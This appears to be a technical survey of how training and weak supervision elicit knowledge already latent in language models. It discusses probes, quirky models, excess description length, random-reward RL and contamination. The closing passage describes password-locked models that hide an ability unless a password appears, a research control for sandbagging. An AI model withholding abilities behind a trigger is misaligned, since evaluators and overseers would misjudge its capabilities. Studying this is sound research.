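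Some behaviors are hard to reach because they require a long series of unlikely steps. Li and Liu describe these behaviors as lying behind a barrier. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the proof about once in 170,000 attempts. If training on simpler problems raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the proof 60% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in this way, by improving steps the base model could already perform. One could equally say that the training elicited existing abilities, since the model could already perform each step some of the time.

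Whether training seems to have created a new ability depends on where researchers cut off the accessible support. On the 29 problems in Du and colleagues' experiment, the original model had an average pass@4 of 60%. With a budget of four attempts per problem, training would therefore seem to have created the ability to solve about 40% of them, but with a budget of 64 it would seem to have created none. Li and Liu point out that the support depends on the model, the budget, and how researchers sample and judge answers.

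Even a very large number of samples doesn't settle what the student knows. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving, however small. It proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with at least a chosen probability τ, which makes the required reliability explicit.

Small sampling budgets, on the other hand, can miss real abilities. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Researchers should therefore choose the cut-off before they see the results and report whether a different cut-off would change their conclusion.

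A model can always produce either answer to a yes-or-no question, so researchers have to look for information that separates right answers from wrong ones. This information may not appear in the model's outputs.

### Reading knowledge from activations

As a model processes a question, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is yes. Researchers train the probe's weights on questions with known answers and leave the model unchanged.

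Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on the final activations of their strong models. Averaged over some of their language tasks, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on correct labels, original model | 72% |
| Model fine-tuned on weak labels, then probe trained on correct labels | 78% |
| Model fine-tuned on correct labels | 82% |

Guessing would score about 50% on these tasks, so a score of 72% suggests that the original models already contained relevant information. Fine-tuning on weak labels then closed 60% of the gap between the original probe and full fine-tuning, even though many of those labels were wrong. The probes needed correct labels, so this method can be used to study models but not to supervise them when nobody knows the answers.

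Burns and colleagues connect the rise in probe accuracy from 72% to 78% with salience, since weak training made the right answers easier to read from the activations. But accuracy would also rise if the weak labels had taught the models something new. Tracking probe accuracy across checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) can help separate these possibilities.

A model's outputs can also change while the relevant internal information stays much the same. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved results by changing the distribution of final outputs, without reshaping how the model represented arithmetic errors.

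### Testing probes on knowledge known to be present

Researchers need positive controls to test whether probes can detect knowledge that a model doesn't express. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 of these controls by fine-tuning eight models on 12 datasets. Each quirky model answers correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes systematic mistakes when the name is "Bob". In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

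Mallen and colleagues trained probes on activations from Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A probe could have learned to read either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give, because the two are the same for Alice. The two differ for Bob, so the test shows which one it learned.

The probes' outputs mostly continued to match the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest ones. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, about 75% of the way from the floor of 0.53, for probes that had learned Bob's answers, to the ceiling of 0.87, for probes that had learned the correct answers from Alice's prompts.

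Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. The 72% figure therefore warrants caution, because Burns and colleagues probed only the final activations and may have missed information in earlier layers.

The results also depended on how the questions were worded. For one model, the average share of the gap recovered fell from 63% to 41% when the questions followed many different templates, and rose back to 61% when each question ended with the same request to judge whether the statement was correct.

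Mallen and colleagues trained every quirky model to give the correct answers in Alice's contexts. Knowledge that a model acquired in pretraining and never practiced expressing may be harder for a probe to find.

In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman and colleagues looked for such knowledge by asking three open-weight language models factual questions. They collected correct and incorrect answers to each question and measured how often a correct answer ranked above an incorrect one. A question with two correct answers and five incorrect ones gives ten pairs, and a model that ranks seven of them correctly scores 0.7.

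They ranked the answers by the probabilities the model gave them and, separately, by a probe that read the model's activations. The probe scored an average of 40% higher in relative terms, as when a score rises from 0.5 to 0.7. For some questions, the probe ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Repeated sampling alone would have suggested that the model didn't know these facts.

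Recognizing an answer is easier for a model than producing one. The probe also learned from labeled examples, which were not used to adjust the model's own probabilities. A probe's advantage is evidence of hidden knowledge only if the probe did not learn to answer the questions from those examples.

### When the probe learns the task

A probe can memorize answers that the model doesn't know. If a model produces 4,096 activations at each layer, a linear probe trained on one layer can fit almost any labels for 4,000 questions perfectly, even random ones. Researchers therefore test probes on new questions, where memorized answers don't help.

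A probe's accuracy on new examples still doesn't prove that the model knew the answers. Suppose a model's activations record which words appear in a film review but not whether the reviewer liked the film. A probe trained on labeled reviews could learn that "superb" usually means praise and "tedious" usually means complaint. It would then do well on new reviews, but it would have learned something from the labels that the model did not know.

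In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the model represents or what the probe learned. Researchers were using probes to find out whether language models represent grammar, for example whether a word is a noun or a verb. Hewitt and Liang added a second task, for which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The model could not have learned these labels in pretraining, so a probe that predicted them must have memorized them.

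They called the difference between the two scores selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task, while a simpler probe scores 95% and 70%. The simpler probe provides better evidence about the model because its selectivity is 25 points instead of 5. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of the time were not selective. Selectivity also changed their comparison of two layers in the language model ELMo. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate at identifying parts of speech, but probes on the second were much more selective.

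A control task for weak-to-strong research needs to assign random labels to something that appears in both the training and test data. With film reviews, researchers could give each film a random label, train the probe on some reviews of every film, and test it on other reviews of the same films. If they labeled each review at random instead, every probe would score about 50% on new reviews, so the scores wouldn't measure how much a probe can memorize.

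Control tasks measure how easily a probe memorizes arbitrary labels, but the probe might also have learned a simple general rule, such as looking for the word "superb". To test for this, researchers can train a similar classifier on word counts alone. If the word-count classifier scores 74% and the probe scores 80%, only the six-point difference needs an explanation beyond vocabulary. Researchers can also train the same probe on a network with no pretraining and compare the results. Limiting the number of labels gives the probe less opportunity to learn the task from them.

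### When the baseline is poor

A low baseline score doesn't show that the student lacks the knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B failed about 90% of Yue and colleagues' held-out problems when given one attempt at each, but solved 69% within 256 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues found facts that even 1,000 attempts did not bring out.

Some models can't be tested by prompting. In the image experiment by Burns and colleagues, the students had learned from pictures without category labels, so there was no way to prompt them for a picture's category. They still became more accurate than their supervisor after training on its labels.

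A probe can also miss knowledge the model has, if it reads the wrong layer or if the model stores the information in a form that a linear probe can't extract. A failed probe is stronger evidence that the knowledge is absent when the same method succeeds on a positive control, such as a quirky model of similar size trained on a similar task. Even then, the knowledge researchers hid in the control may be easier to find than whatever the student learned in pretraining.

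A high baseline is easier to interpret but does not prove that elicitation caused a later gain. The student may instead have learned a different rule from the weak labels, without using its existing knowledge. The baseline shows that the student had relevant knowledge before weak training, but researchers need other tests to find out whether the training elicited it.

### The ceiling is trained too

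The strong ceiling is also an imperfect measure of what the student knows, because training on correct labels can teach the model new abilities. In the probe experiment by Burns and colleagues, fine-tuning on correct labels scored ten points higher than the probe on the original model. The gap may reflect knowledge that the probe couldn't detect, or abilities that the model gained from the labels.

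The ceiling also changes with the training method. On the reward-modeling task, extra training on the text of the chatbot replies raised both the student's accuracy and the ceiling. Burns and colleagues therefore recalculated PGR with the new ceiling and still found an improvement of 10 to 20 points. The same pretrained model had two ceilings, so at most one of them can equal what it knew after pretraining.

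PGR depends on this choice. With a supervisor at 60% and a student at 75%, raising the ceiling from 85% to 90% lowers PGR from 0.6 to 0.5, even though the student hasn't changed.

The ceiling can also be too low, because fine-tuning on a small or narrow set of correct labels may leave some of the model's knowledge unused.

Reporting the best baseline alongside the ceiling makes both easier to interpret. If the original model already scores 78% with a good zero-shot prompt and the ceiling is 85%, fine-tuning on correct labels can have taught it at most the remaining seven points. If the original model's best score by any method is 52%, the ceiling is almost no evidence of what it knew beforehand.

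## Measuring how much the labels had to supply

Eliciting what a student already knows should take only a few labels, far fewer than teaching it a new task. Ebbinghaus used the same reasoning when he measured memory by the time saved in relearning. If the student is a language model, researchers can also measure, in bits, how much information it absorbed from its labels.

### Counting the bits

A label supplies more information when the model gives it a lower probability. If the model gives a label probability p, the label supplies −log₂(p) bits. A label with a probability of 50% supplies 1 bit, one with 87% supplies about 0.2 bits, and one with 12.5% supplies 3 bits. This quantity is also the loss that fine-tuning usually minimizes.

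Prequential coding adds up the bits needed to encode each label over a training run. Donoway and colleagues explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a pretrained model. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the labels. She uses the model's current predictions to compress the first label and sends it to Bob. Both then train their copies on that label, which keeps the copies identical, and move on to the next one. At the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, and the total code length is the number of bits she sent.

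Not all of those bits improved the model. If the trained model still needs 0.2 bits per label on new questions, then roughly that much of each training label was detail that the model never learned to predict. Excess description length, or EDL, subtracts this part:

EDL = total code length on the first pass − n × final test loss

Here n is the number of training labels, and the final test loss is the average code length per label on new questions after training. Training may continue for several passes, but only the first counts toward the code length, because Bob has all the labels after that.

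Suppose two students each train on 1,000 yes-or-no labels. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1.0 bits per label, and end at 0.2. Student A reaches 0.2 after 4 labels and stays there. Its code length is 4 × 1.0 + 996 × 0.2 = 203.2 bits, so its EDL is 203.2 − 1,000 × 0.2 = 3.2 bits. Student B's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 labels and averages 0.6, so its code length is 600 bits and its EDL is 400 bits.

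The students look the same before training and after it, so PGR could not tell them apart. EDL can, but it depends on how many labels they receive:

| Labels | A's total EDL | A's EDL per label | B's total EDL | B's EDL per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.032 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.0032 | 400 | 0.4 |
| 2,000 | 3.2 | 0.0016 | 400 | 0.2 |

With 100 labels, A and B have nearly equal total EDL, but A's test loss has fallen by 0.8 bits and B's by only 0.08. A low EDL therefore suggests elicitation only if the student has also improved a lot. Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per label to fall from the start in elicitation, as it does for A, and to rise for a while in teaching, as it does for B.

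They explain the rise with a task that has many separate concepts, each of which the student learns from one example. Early on, the student has met few of the concepts, so it does badly on most new questions. As it meets more of them, what it has learned from the labels helps with a larger share of the test. If there are 100 concepts and learning one saves 1 bit on each question about it, EDL per label peaks at about 0.3 bits after some 180 examples. After that, most examples repeat concepts the student already knows.

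### Random labels, decisive examples and format

Donoway and colleagues use several other simple cases to show what EDL does and doesn't count. If the labels are coin flips, a student needs about 1,000 bits to encode 1,000 of them. Even if the student memorizes them all, it still needs about 1 bit per label on new questions, so its EDL is zero. If memorizing also makes it overconfident, its test loss rises above 1 bit per label and its EDL can turn negative.

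A single label can also supply more than one bit. Suppose a student has eight equally likely rules, seven of which give "no" for a certain question and one "yes". A "yes" label supplies 3 bits and identifies the rule that applies, so the student can then answer every other question the rule covers. If the student had already learned all eight rules in pretraining, the label only identified which one to use. Three labels in pirate slang did much the same in the example by Somerstep and colleagues.

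The format of the labels can make EDL misleading. Suppose the labels begin with "The answer is", and this wording adds 10 bits to the student's loss on each of the first five examples and nothing afterward. That adds 50 bits to its EDL, whether or not it has learned anything about the answers. A rapid early fall in loss can therefore look like elicitation when the student has only learned the wording. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the part of the output that contains the answer.

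EDL also depends on the training procedure. If a low learning rate delayed Student A's improvement until after 40 labels, its EDL would be 32 bits instead of 3.2, even though its knowledge before training would be the same. Comparisons between students are fair only if they are trained with the same procedure.

Rare abilities are easy to miss. If a rule saves 1 bit per question but applies to only 1% of questions, learning it lowers the average loss by 0.01 bits. A student could learn a new rule for unusual cases and still have a low EDL.

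A low EDL may also mean that the task was simple. A network with no pretraining could quickly learn to answer "yes" whenever a question contains a particular symbol. As in savings experiments, we therefore need to compare the student with a learner that lacks the relevant experience. If the pretrained student absorbs 3 bits and an otherwise identical network without pretraining absorbs 400 to do equally well, pretraining very likely supplied the difference.

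### Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning

Experiments support the main prediction. *Bits That Count*, presented in 2026, reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large fraction of its maximum performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning.

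Donoway and colleagues also list findings from companion experiments on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. EDL fell to nearly zero when they randomly shuffled the labels. Teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand cut the information it later needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The second finding matters more because the experiment changed what the model knew, which makes the result evidence that prior knowledge causes the low EDL.

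Another way to limit information is to restrict how much of the model can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from 2025, did this by training only a few randomly chosen parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. As few as 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took between thousands and tens of thousands. (This gap starts from the untrained student's score, so these percentages are not PGRs.)

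If each parameter takes up 32 bits, training can write at most 3,200 bits into 100 of them. That is tiny for a language model, but it is eight times what Student B absorbed, so the limit doesn't rule out teaching a simple task. According to Donoway and colleagues, parameters usually store far less than their size allows. The 95% figure is weaker evidence of elicitation, since 10,000 parameters could hold up to 320,000 bits.

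### One training example

Reinforcement learning has improved models using even less information. EDL applies only to supervised fine-tuning, where the model trains directly on the labels, but we can still ask how much information the answers supplied in reinforcement learning.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small math model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single geometry problem. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same result.

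An algebra problem worked about as well, and the researchers examined it in more detail. The task is to find the speed of the wind from its pressure on a sail, and the only difficult step for the untrained model was taking the cube root of 2,048. The correct value is about 12.7, but the dataset's label is 12.8. The untrained model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%. A label that the model already produces 6.3% of the time supplies about 4 bits of information. Each training step checked 1,024 attempts against that same label, so the repeated checks added no further information about the answer.

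The researchers also supplied information by choosing the problem from 1,209 candidates, with the help of an earlier training run on the full set. Such a choice can convey up to about 10 bits. This information was probably not essential, because most of the other single problems they tried also raised the score by about 30 points or more.

They then changed the label, reporting the best score each run reached:

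| Training signal | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| The dataset's label, 12.8 | 74.8% |
| The more accurate label, 12.7 | 73.4% |
| A wrong answer the model sometimes gives, 4 | 57.0% |
| An absurd answer, 929725 | 64.4% |
| No reward, only a term that encourages varied outputs | 63.4% |

The model almost never produced the label 929725, so training on it provided almost no reward, but the model still gained 28 points, compared with 39 for the dataset's label. The wrong answer 4 did worse than 929725, presumably because it rewarded faulty reasoning.

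Much of the improvement therefore had nothing to do with the answer. On one test problem, the untrained model repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave a final answer. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gain to correcting failures like this, both with one example and with the full set. Training on the sail problem also produced a clear improvement beyond these corrections. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from a different model family, improved much less. Its score rose from 40.8% to 45.8% with one example and to 43.2% with all 1,209.

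### Random rewards

If a wrong label can help, the next step is to remove the information altogether. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including one that ignored the model's answers and was assigned at random. The gains on MATH-500 were:

| What training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
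| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Correct answers to a single problem | 26.0 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random attempts | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, notes that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. The gains also largely disappeared on problems from a 2025 math competition. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why random rewards helped some models and not others.

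*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping, a feature of the training algorithm that limits how far the probability of each piece of text can move in one update. If the limit is a 20% relative change, a word with a probability of 10% reaches the upper limit at 12%, but a word at 90% can never reach it, since that would require 108%. Random rewards raise probabilities about as often as they lower them, but the limit restricts increases only for the less likely words, so over many updates the model drifts toward what it already tended to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in a style that resembles computer code, which works well on math problems.

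*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this and calculates that the effect of clipping is too small. It points instead to the model's strength. A model that is usually right makes few mistakes for random rewards to reinforce, so the training harms it less and is more likely to help.

The third explanation is that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and reached the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen could not complete any problems from a newer set.

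Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on them. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve performance, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made it worse.

They also found that the starting score was too low. Putting each question in Qwen's standard chat format made the base model much less accurate, and the gains from reinforcement learning mostly restored the accuracy it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the same objection to several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing the papers' reported starting scores with official or standardized ones.

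Strictly speaking, recalling a memorized answer is also elicitation, since the model already had the information and training brought it out. But recall doesn't help with questions whose answers nobody has written down.

Memorization probably isn't the whole explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found large gains from incorrect rewards in the newer Qwen3-8B, with weaker signs that training had activated memorized answers. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took publicly released copies of OLMo-2, saved at many points during its training, and trained them on arithmetic word problems with either correct or random rewards. They found gains on newly generated problems.

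An early copy barely improved with either correct or random rewards. A copy from the end of the main pretraining stage, which initially solved 2.5% of the problems, gained an average of 79.5 points with correct rewards but only 4.3 with random ones. A copy from early in the next stage, which used a more selective mix of data, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points with random rewards.

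The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the rest did far worse. Across 12 copies from this stage, the average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and it exceeded 10 points for only three. Developers need correct answers to identify the successful runs, so those without any could not rely on this method.

The successes are still informative, because Mao and colleagues prove that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Two further experiments suggest where the information came from. In one, they trained two copies of the model on the same attempts with the same random rewards. The later copy gained more, so the gain depended partly on what was already in the model. In the other, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a math problem,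 one copy rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction contained no answers, but it indicated which of the model's abilities to use.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned a more reliable way of producing answers. Their results also show why we can conclude little from a failure with random rewards. The copy that gained 4.3 points from random rewards gained 79.5 from correct ones, and we can't tell from this comparison how much of the larger gain came from teaching the model something new.

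### Training without labels

Random rewards are an inefficient way to use what a model knows. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had the model label its own training data instead. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for the set of labels that makes the most sense to the model as a whole. It gives each possible set a score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

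Mutual predictability is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each label given all the others, so it is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. The second term penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same math problem as correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search proceeds step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions this creates. It keeps a change that raises the score. It also occasionally keeps one that lowers the score, which helps it recover from a bad start, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

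Suppose the examples include the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", along with the reverse of each. Labeling both claims true and both reversals false avoids contradictions and fits an idea of harmlessness the model already has. Labeling the first claim true and the second false can also avoid contradictions, but those labels are harder for the model to predict from each other.

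The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had chosen:

| Task | Model's own labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Judging math solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% with correct labels |
| Judging whether answers are true | 90.9% | 92.0% with correct labels |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | 68.0% | 65.5% with labels from human annotators |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% with correct labels |

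On the first three tasks, prompting the untrained models without examples often did no better than guessing. On the blog task, human annotators got only 60% right. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code.

These results are hard to explain as teaching, because no outside labels supplied the task. Contamination may be a concern for the public datasets. The researchers couldn't inspect Llama's pretraining data, but they say the assistant's training data was certainly not part of Claude's pretraining data.

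Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which the method should fail. They decided to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing. The model could obviously recognize the word "sun", but nothing connected it with quality. They say such a concept is not salient to the model. A few labels would have shown the model which of the many things it could recognize mattered here.

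Wen and colleagues discuss an older criticism of unsupervised methods, which is that many prominent features of a text can satisfy simple consistency rules, so a search may settle on something other than the truth. Mutual predictability narrows the options but doesn't remove the problem, because it favors whichever concept is most coherent to the model. For a difficult question, that might be what most people believe.

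*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that the method's search for labels is unsupervised but that training as a whole is semi-supervised if we count pretraining. People also write the task description, which specifies whether the model should look for truth, helpfulness or something else. The same paper shows that the most coherent set of behaviors is the one with the shortest description for the pretrained model. In terms of prequential coding, the method looks for labels that the model can encode in few bits, so it works only if the correct labels are among them.

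### What changes when the labels are weak

A weak label contains information about the correct answer and about the supervisor, and EDL counts both. Suppose a supervisor mislabels 20% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random. A strong student that already knows the answers works out the task after four labels. From then on, it assigns 80% probability to the correct answer, matching the supervisor's accuracy. Encoding each weak label still takes 0.72 bits on average, because the student can't predict the random mistakes. The student's EDL is 4 × (1 − 0.72), or about 1.1 bits, although it now answers every question correctly.

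Suppose the supervisor makes the same number of mistakes, but only on kinds of question the student can learn to recognize. The student again works out the task after four labels. Over the remaining 996, it learns which kinds of question the supervisor gets wrong, and its loss on weak labels falls steadily from 0.72 bits to zero. Its EDL is about 364 bits. Nearly all of that is information about the supervisor's mistakes, and learning it lowers the student's accuracy from 100% to 80%.

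A high EDL on weak labels therefore doesn't show that the student had to learn the task. A low EDL also doesn't show that the student is using its own knowledge of the answers, since a few labels might be enough to make it imitate the supervisor.

Testing the student on correct answers while still using weak labels for the code length greatly overestimates how much the student absorbed. In the example with random mistakes, the code length is 723 bits. The student gives each correct answer an 80% probability, a loss of 0.32 bits per question, or 322 bits over 1,000 questions. The difference is 401 bits, but the student absorbed only about one. The rest is mostly noise in the weak labels that the student never learned.

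A better method is to train one copy of the student on correct labels and another on weak labels, then test each on new labels of the kind it trained on. In the example with predictable mistakes, the student needs 4 bits to learn from correct labels and 364 to learn from weak ones. The difference of 360 bits is roughly what it learned about the supervisor. This is only an estimate, because different labels also change how training proceeds. Training a third copy on labels with the same number of mistakes as the weak labels, but in random places, would show how much of the difference comes from the pattern of the mistakes.

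Researchers should also track the student's accuracy against the correct answers throughout training. If it rises over the first few labels and then falls while the student gets better at predicting the supervisor's labels, the early labels probably elicited knowledge and the later ones taught the supervisor's mistakes.

Donoway and colleagues do not separate these two kinds of information. The companion experiments they list include randomly shuffled labels but no labels from a weaker model. Wen and colleagues compared two sets of labels with the same number of mistakes, but did not measure EDL. When they put the labels in a prompt as examples, those the model had chosen for itself worked substantially better than correct labels with random mistakes added. Under error averaging, the opposite should happen, because random mistakes should be the easiest to cancel out. Wen and colleagues suspect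 that the model's own labels fit its understanding of the task better, which suggests that the usefulness of flawed labels depends on more than their accuracy. But those labels came from the strong model itself, and a weaker supervisor's mistakes may not fit the student's understanding nearly as well. The evidence that a few bits are enough comes mainly from students that had correct labels or none at all.

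## Changing what the student knew beforehand

A student can have relevant knowledge before weak training and improve after it without the knowledge causing the improvement. To test whether it did, researchers can train several students on the same weak labels with the same procedure, varying only what the students knew beforehand. A gain from elicitation should be smaller in students that knew less, while a gain from teaching or error averaging can remain.

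Changing what the student knew beforehand is a stronger test than prompts, probes or label counts, which measure a student's knowledge but don't change it. Because every student gets the same labels, differences in their gains can't come from the supervisor's accuracy or its pattern of mistakes. The test doesn't separate elicitation from complementary knowledge, since both depend on something the student already knew.

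In practice, it is hard to change one piece of a model's knowledge and leave everything else alone.

### Students from different stages of pretraining

The easiest way to get a student that knows less is to use an earlier checkpoint of the same model. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used as students all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, two open language models with about 7 billion parameters each. The supervisors were Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, smaller models from the same families.

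The students judged which of two chatbot replies was better, using one dataset about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. The researchers split each dataset into three sets of 4,000 examples: one with correct labels, one for the supervisor to label, and one for testing. Each student went through the weak labels once, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs.

Weak-to-strong generalization essentially failed at roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints. The students' accuracy then climbed past the supervisor's and leveled off, fluctuating for the rest of pretraining. The pattern was similar for OLMo and on both datasets.

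The early failures cover a short part of pretraining. Pythia's developers saved 11 checkpoints in the first 512 training steps and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000, so the fifteenth checkpoint is from step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through. A model at that stage is worse at nearly everything, including learning from labels of any kind, so its failure doesn't show that it lacked knowledge of helpfulness in particular.

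Yao and colleagues also trained linear probes on correct labels to see how well each checkpoint represented the task. They then asked how closely probe accuracy tracked the accuracy of the weakly trained student over the first 50 checkpoints, and did the same for the model's evaluation loss, a general measure of how well it predicts text. The table gives R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line relationship accounts for:

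| Model and task | Probe accuracy | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Probe accuracy was a better predictor than evaluation loss in three of the four cases. This is some evidence that task knowledge matters beyond general progress, which also improves evaluation loss. But part of the correlation may come from the experimental setup. According to the paper's main text, the student was a linear layer on top of a frozen model, so weak training left the pretrained weights unchanged. The probe was also a linear classifier on the model's final layer. The student and the probe would then differ mainly in whether they were trained on weak or correct labels, and we would expect their performance to rise together.

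A frozen student also can't develop new internal features, so weak supervision can teach it little. An early checkpoint might do better if training could change all its weights.

The researchers could control prior knowledge more precisely in a simulation, where the task was to find one direction in a high-dimensional space. They started each student at a chosen alignment with that direction, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect. A student that started at 0.1 never beat its supervisor. Students that started at 0.7 or higher quickly beat the supervisor, then slowly drifted back toward the supervisor's level of error as training continued.

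Yao and colleagues' theory explains why a random start fails. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction typically has an alignment of about 1/√d with the right one, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. That is too little for training to build on, so the student fails even with correct labels. However, the proof assumes a task that a model can't learn from scratch with the data available, so the need for pretraining partly follows from the assumption. They acknowledge that students in other theoretical settings gain without pretraining.

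Experimenters can control for general learning ability by adding a task that pretraining could not have covered, such as the film studio's private rule from earlier. Suppose weak labels of equal accuracy raise an early checkpoint's helpfulness score by 2 points and a late checkpoint's by 12. On the private rule, they raise the scores by 1 and 9 points. The late checkpoint then gains 10 points more than the early one on helpfulness and 8 more on the rule, so better general learning ability could explain most of its advantage on helpfulness.

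Testing many tasks on the same checkpoints would also help. Yao and colleagues list their narrow choice of tasks as a limitation and suggest extending the work to mathematics and code. Models probably learn to recognize a rude reply long before they can check a proof. If the gain on each task appeared just when the model acquired knowledge of that task, the different times would be hard to explain by general learning ability.

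### Pretraining leakage and the AlexNet experiment

Even a fully trained student may be a poor stand-in for a superhuman one because it may have seen people's answers to similar questions during pretraining, a problem Burns and colleagues called pretraining leakage. Their students' pretraining text very likely contained science questions much like those in one of the test datasets, along with people's answers. Nobody will have written down the answers to questions that only a superhuman model can solve. Such a model would have to acquire that knowledge in other ways, such as reinforcement learning, and the knowledge might be harder to elicit.

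Leakage may also have helped with reward modeling, where extra training on the text of chatbot replies improved the results. People or stronger models had written some of those replies, so the student may have learned from the text what good answers look like, even without the preference labels.

Leakage makes elicitation a more plausible explanation of the gains on these tasks, since the students had probably seen people do them. It also makes the gains weaker evidence about whether weak supervision can elicit knowledge that nobody has demonstrated.

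The image experiment by Burns and colleagues avoids most of this problem. The supervisor was AlexNet, an old network. The two students had learned from pictures without category labels, using a method called DINO. The researchers froze the students and trained a linear classifier on top of each, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 pictures. Both students beat AlexNet on 10,000 other pictures.

The students could not have known the names of the categories. But a network can represent pictures of the same kind of bird similarly without having a name for it, and then the labels only have to supply the name. ImageNet, the dataset, has 1,000 categories, with about 40 weak labels for each. AlexNet was wrong on more than 40% of pictures, but if its mistakes for one kind of bird were scattered over several other categories, the most common label would usually still be right. The gain may therefore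 have depended both on the student knowing which pictures belong together and on AlexNet's errors averaging out.

The experiment also holds the weak labels fixed and varies the student. One student gained 4.1 points over AlexNet and the other 7.6. The networks differed in design as well as knowledge, so we can't attribute the larger gain to knowledge alone. Training the same two designs on AlexNet's labels without any pretraining would have shown how much DINO contributed. The students' pretraining also reflected some human judgment, because DINO learned from ImageNet's training pictures, which people had collected category by category.

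### Hiding an ability on purpose

Researchers can also do the opposite and use a student that is certain to have the ability, which makes it a positive control for elicitation. In a password-locked model, developers hide the ability by fine-tuning the model to do its best when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't.

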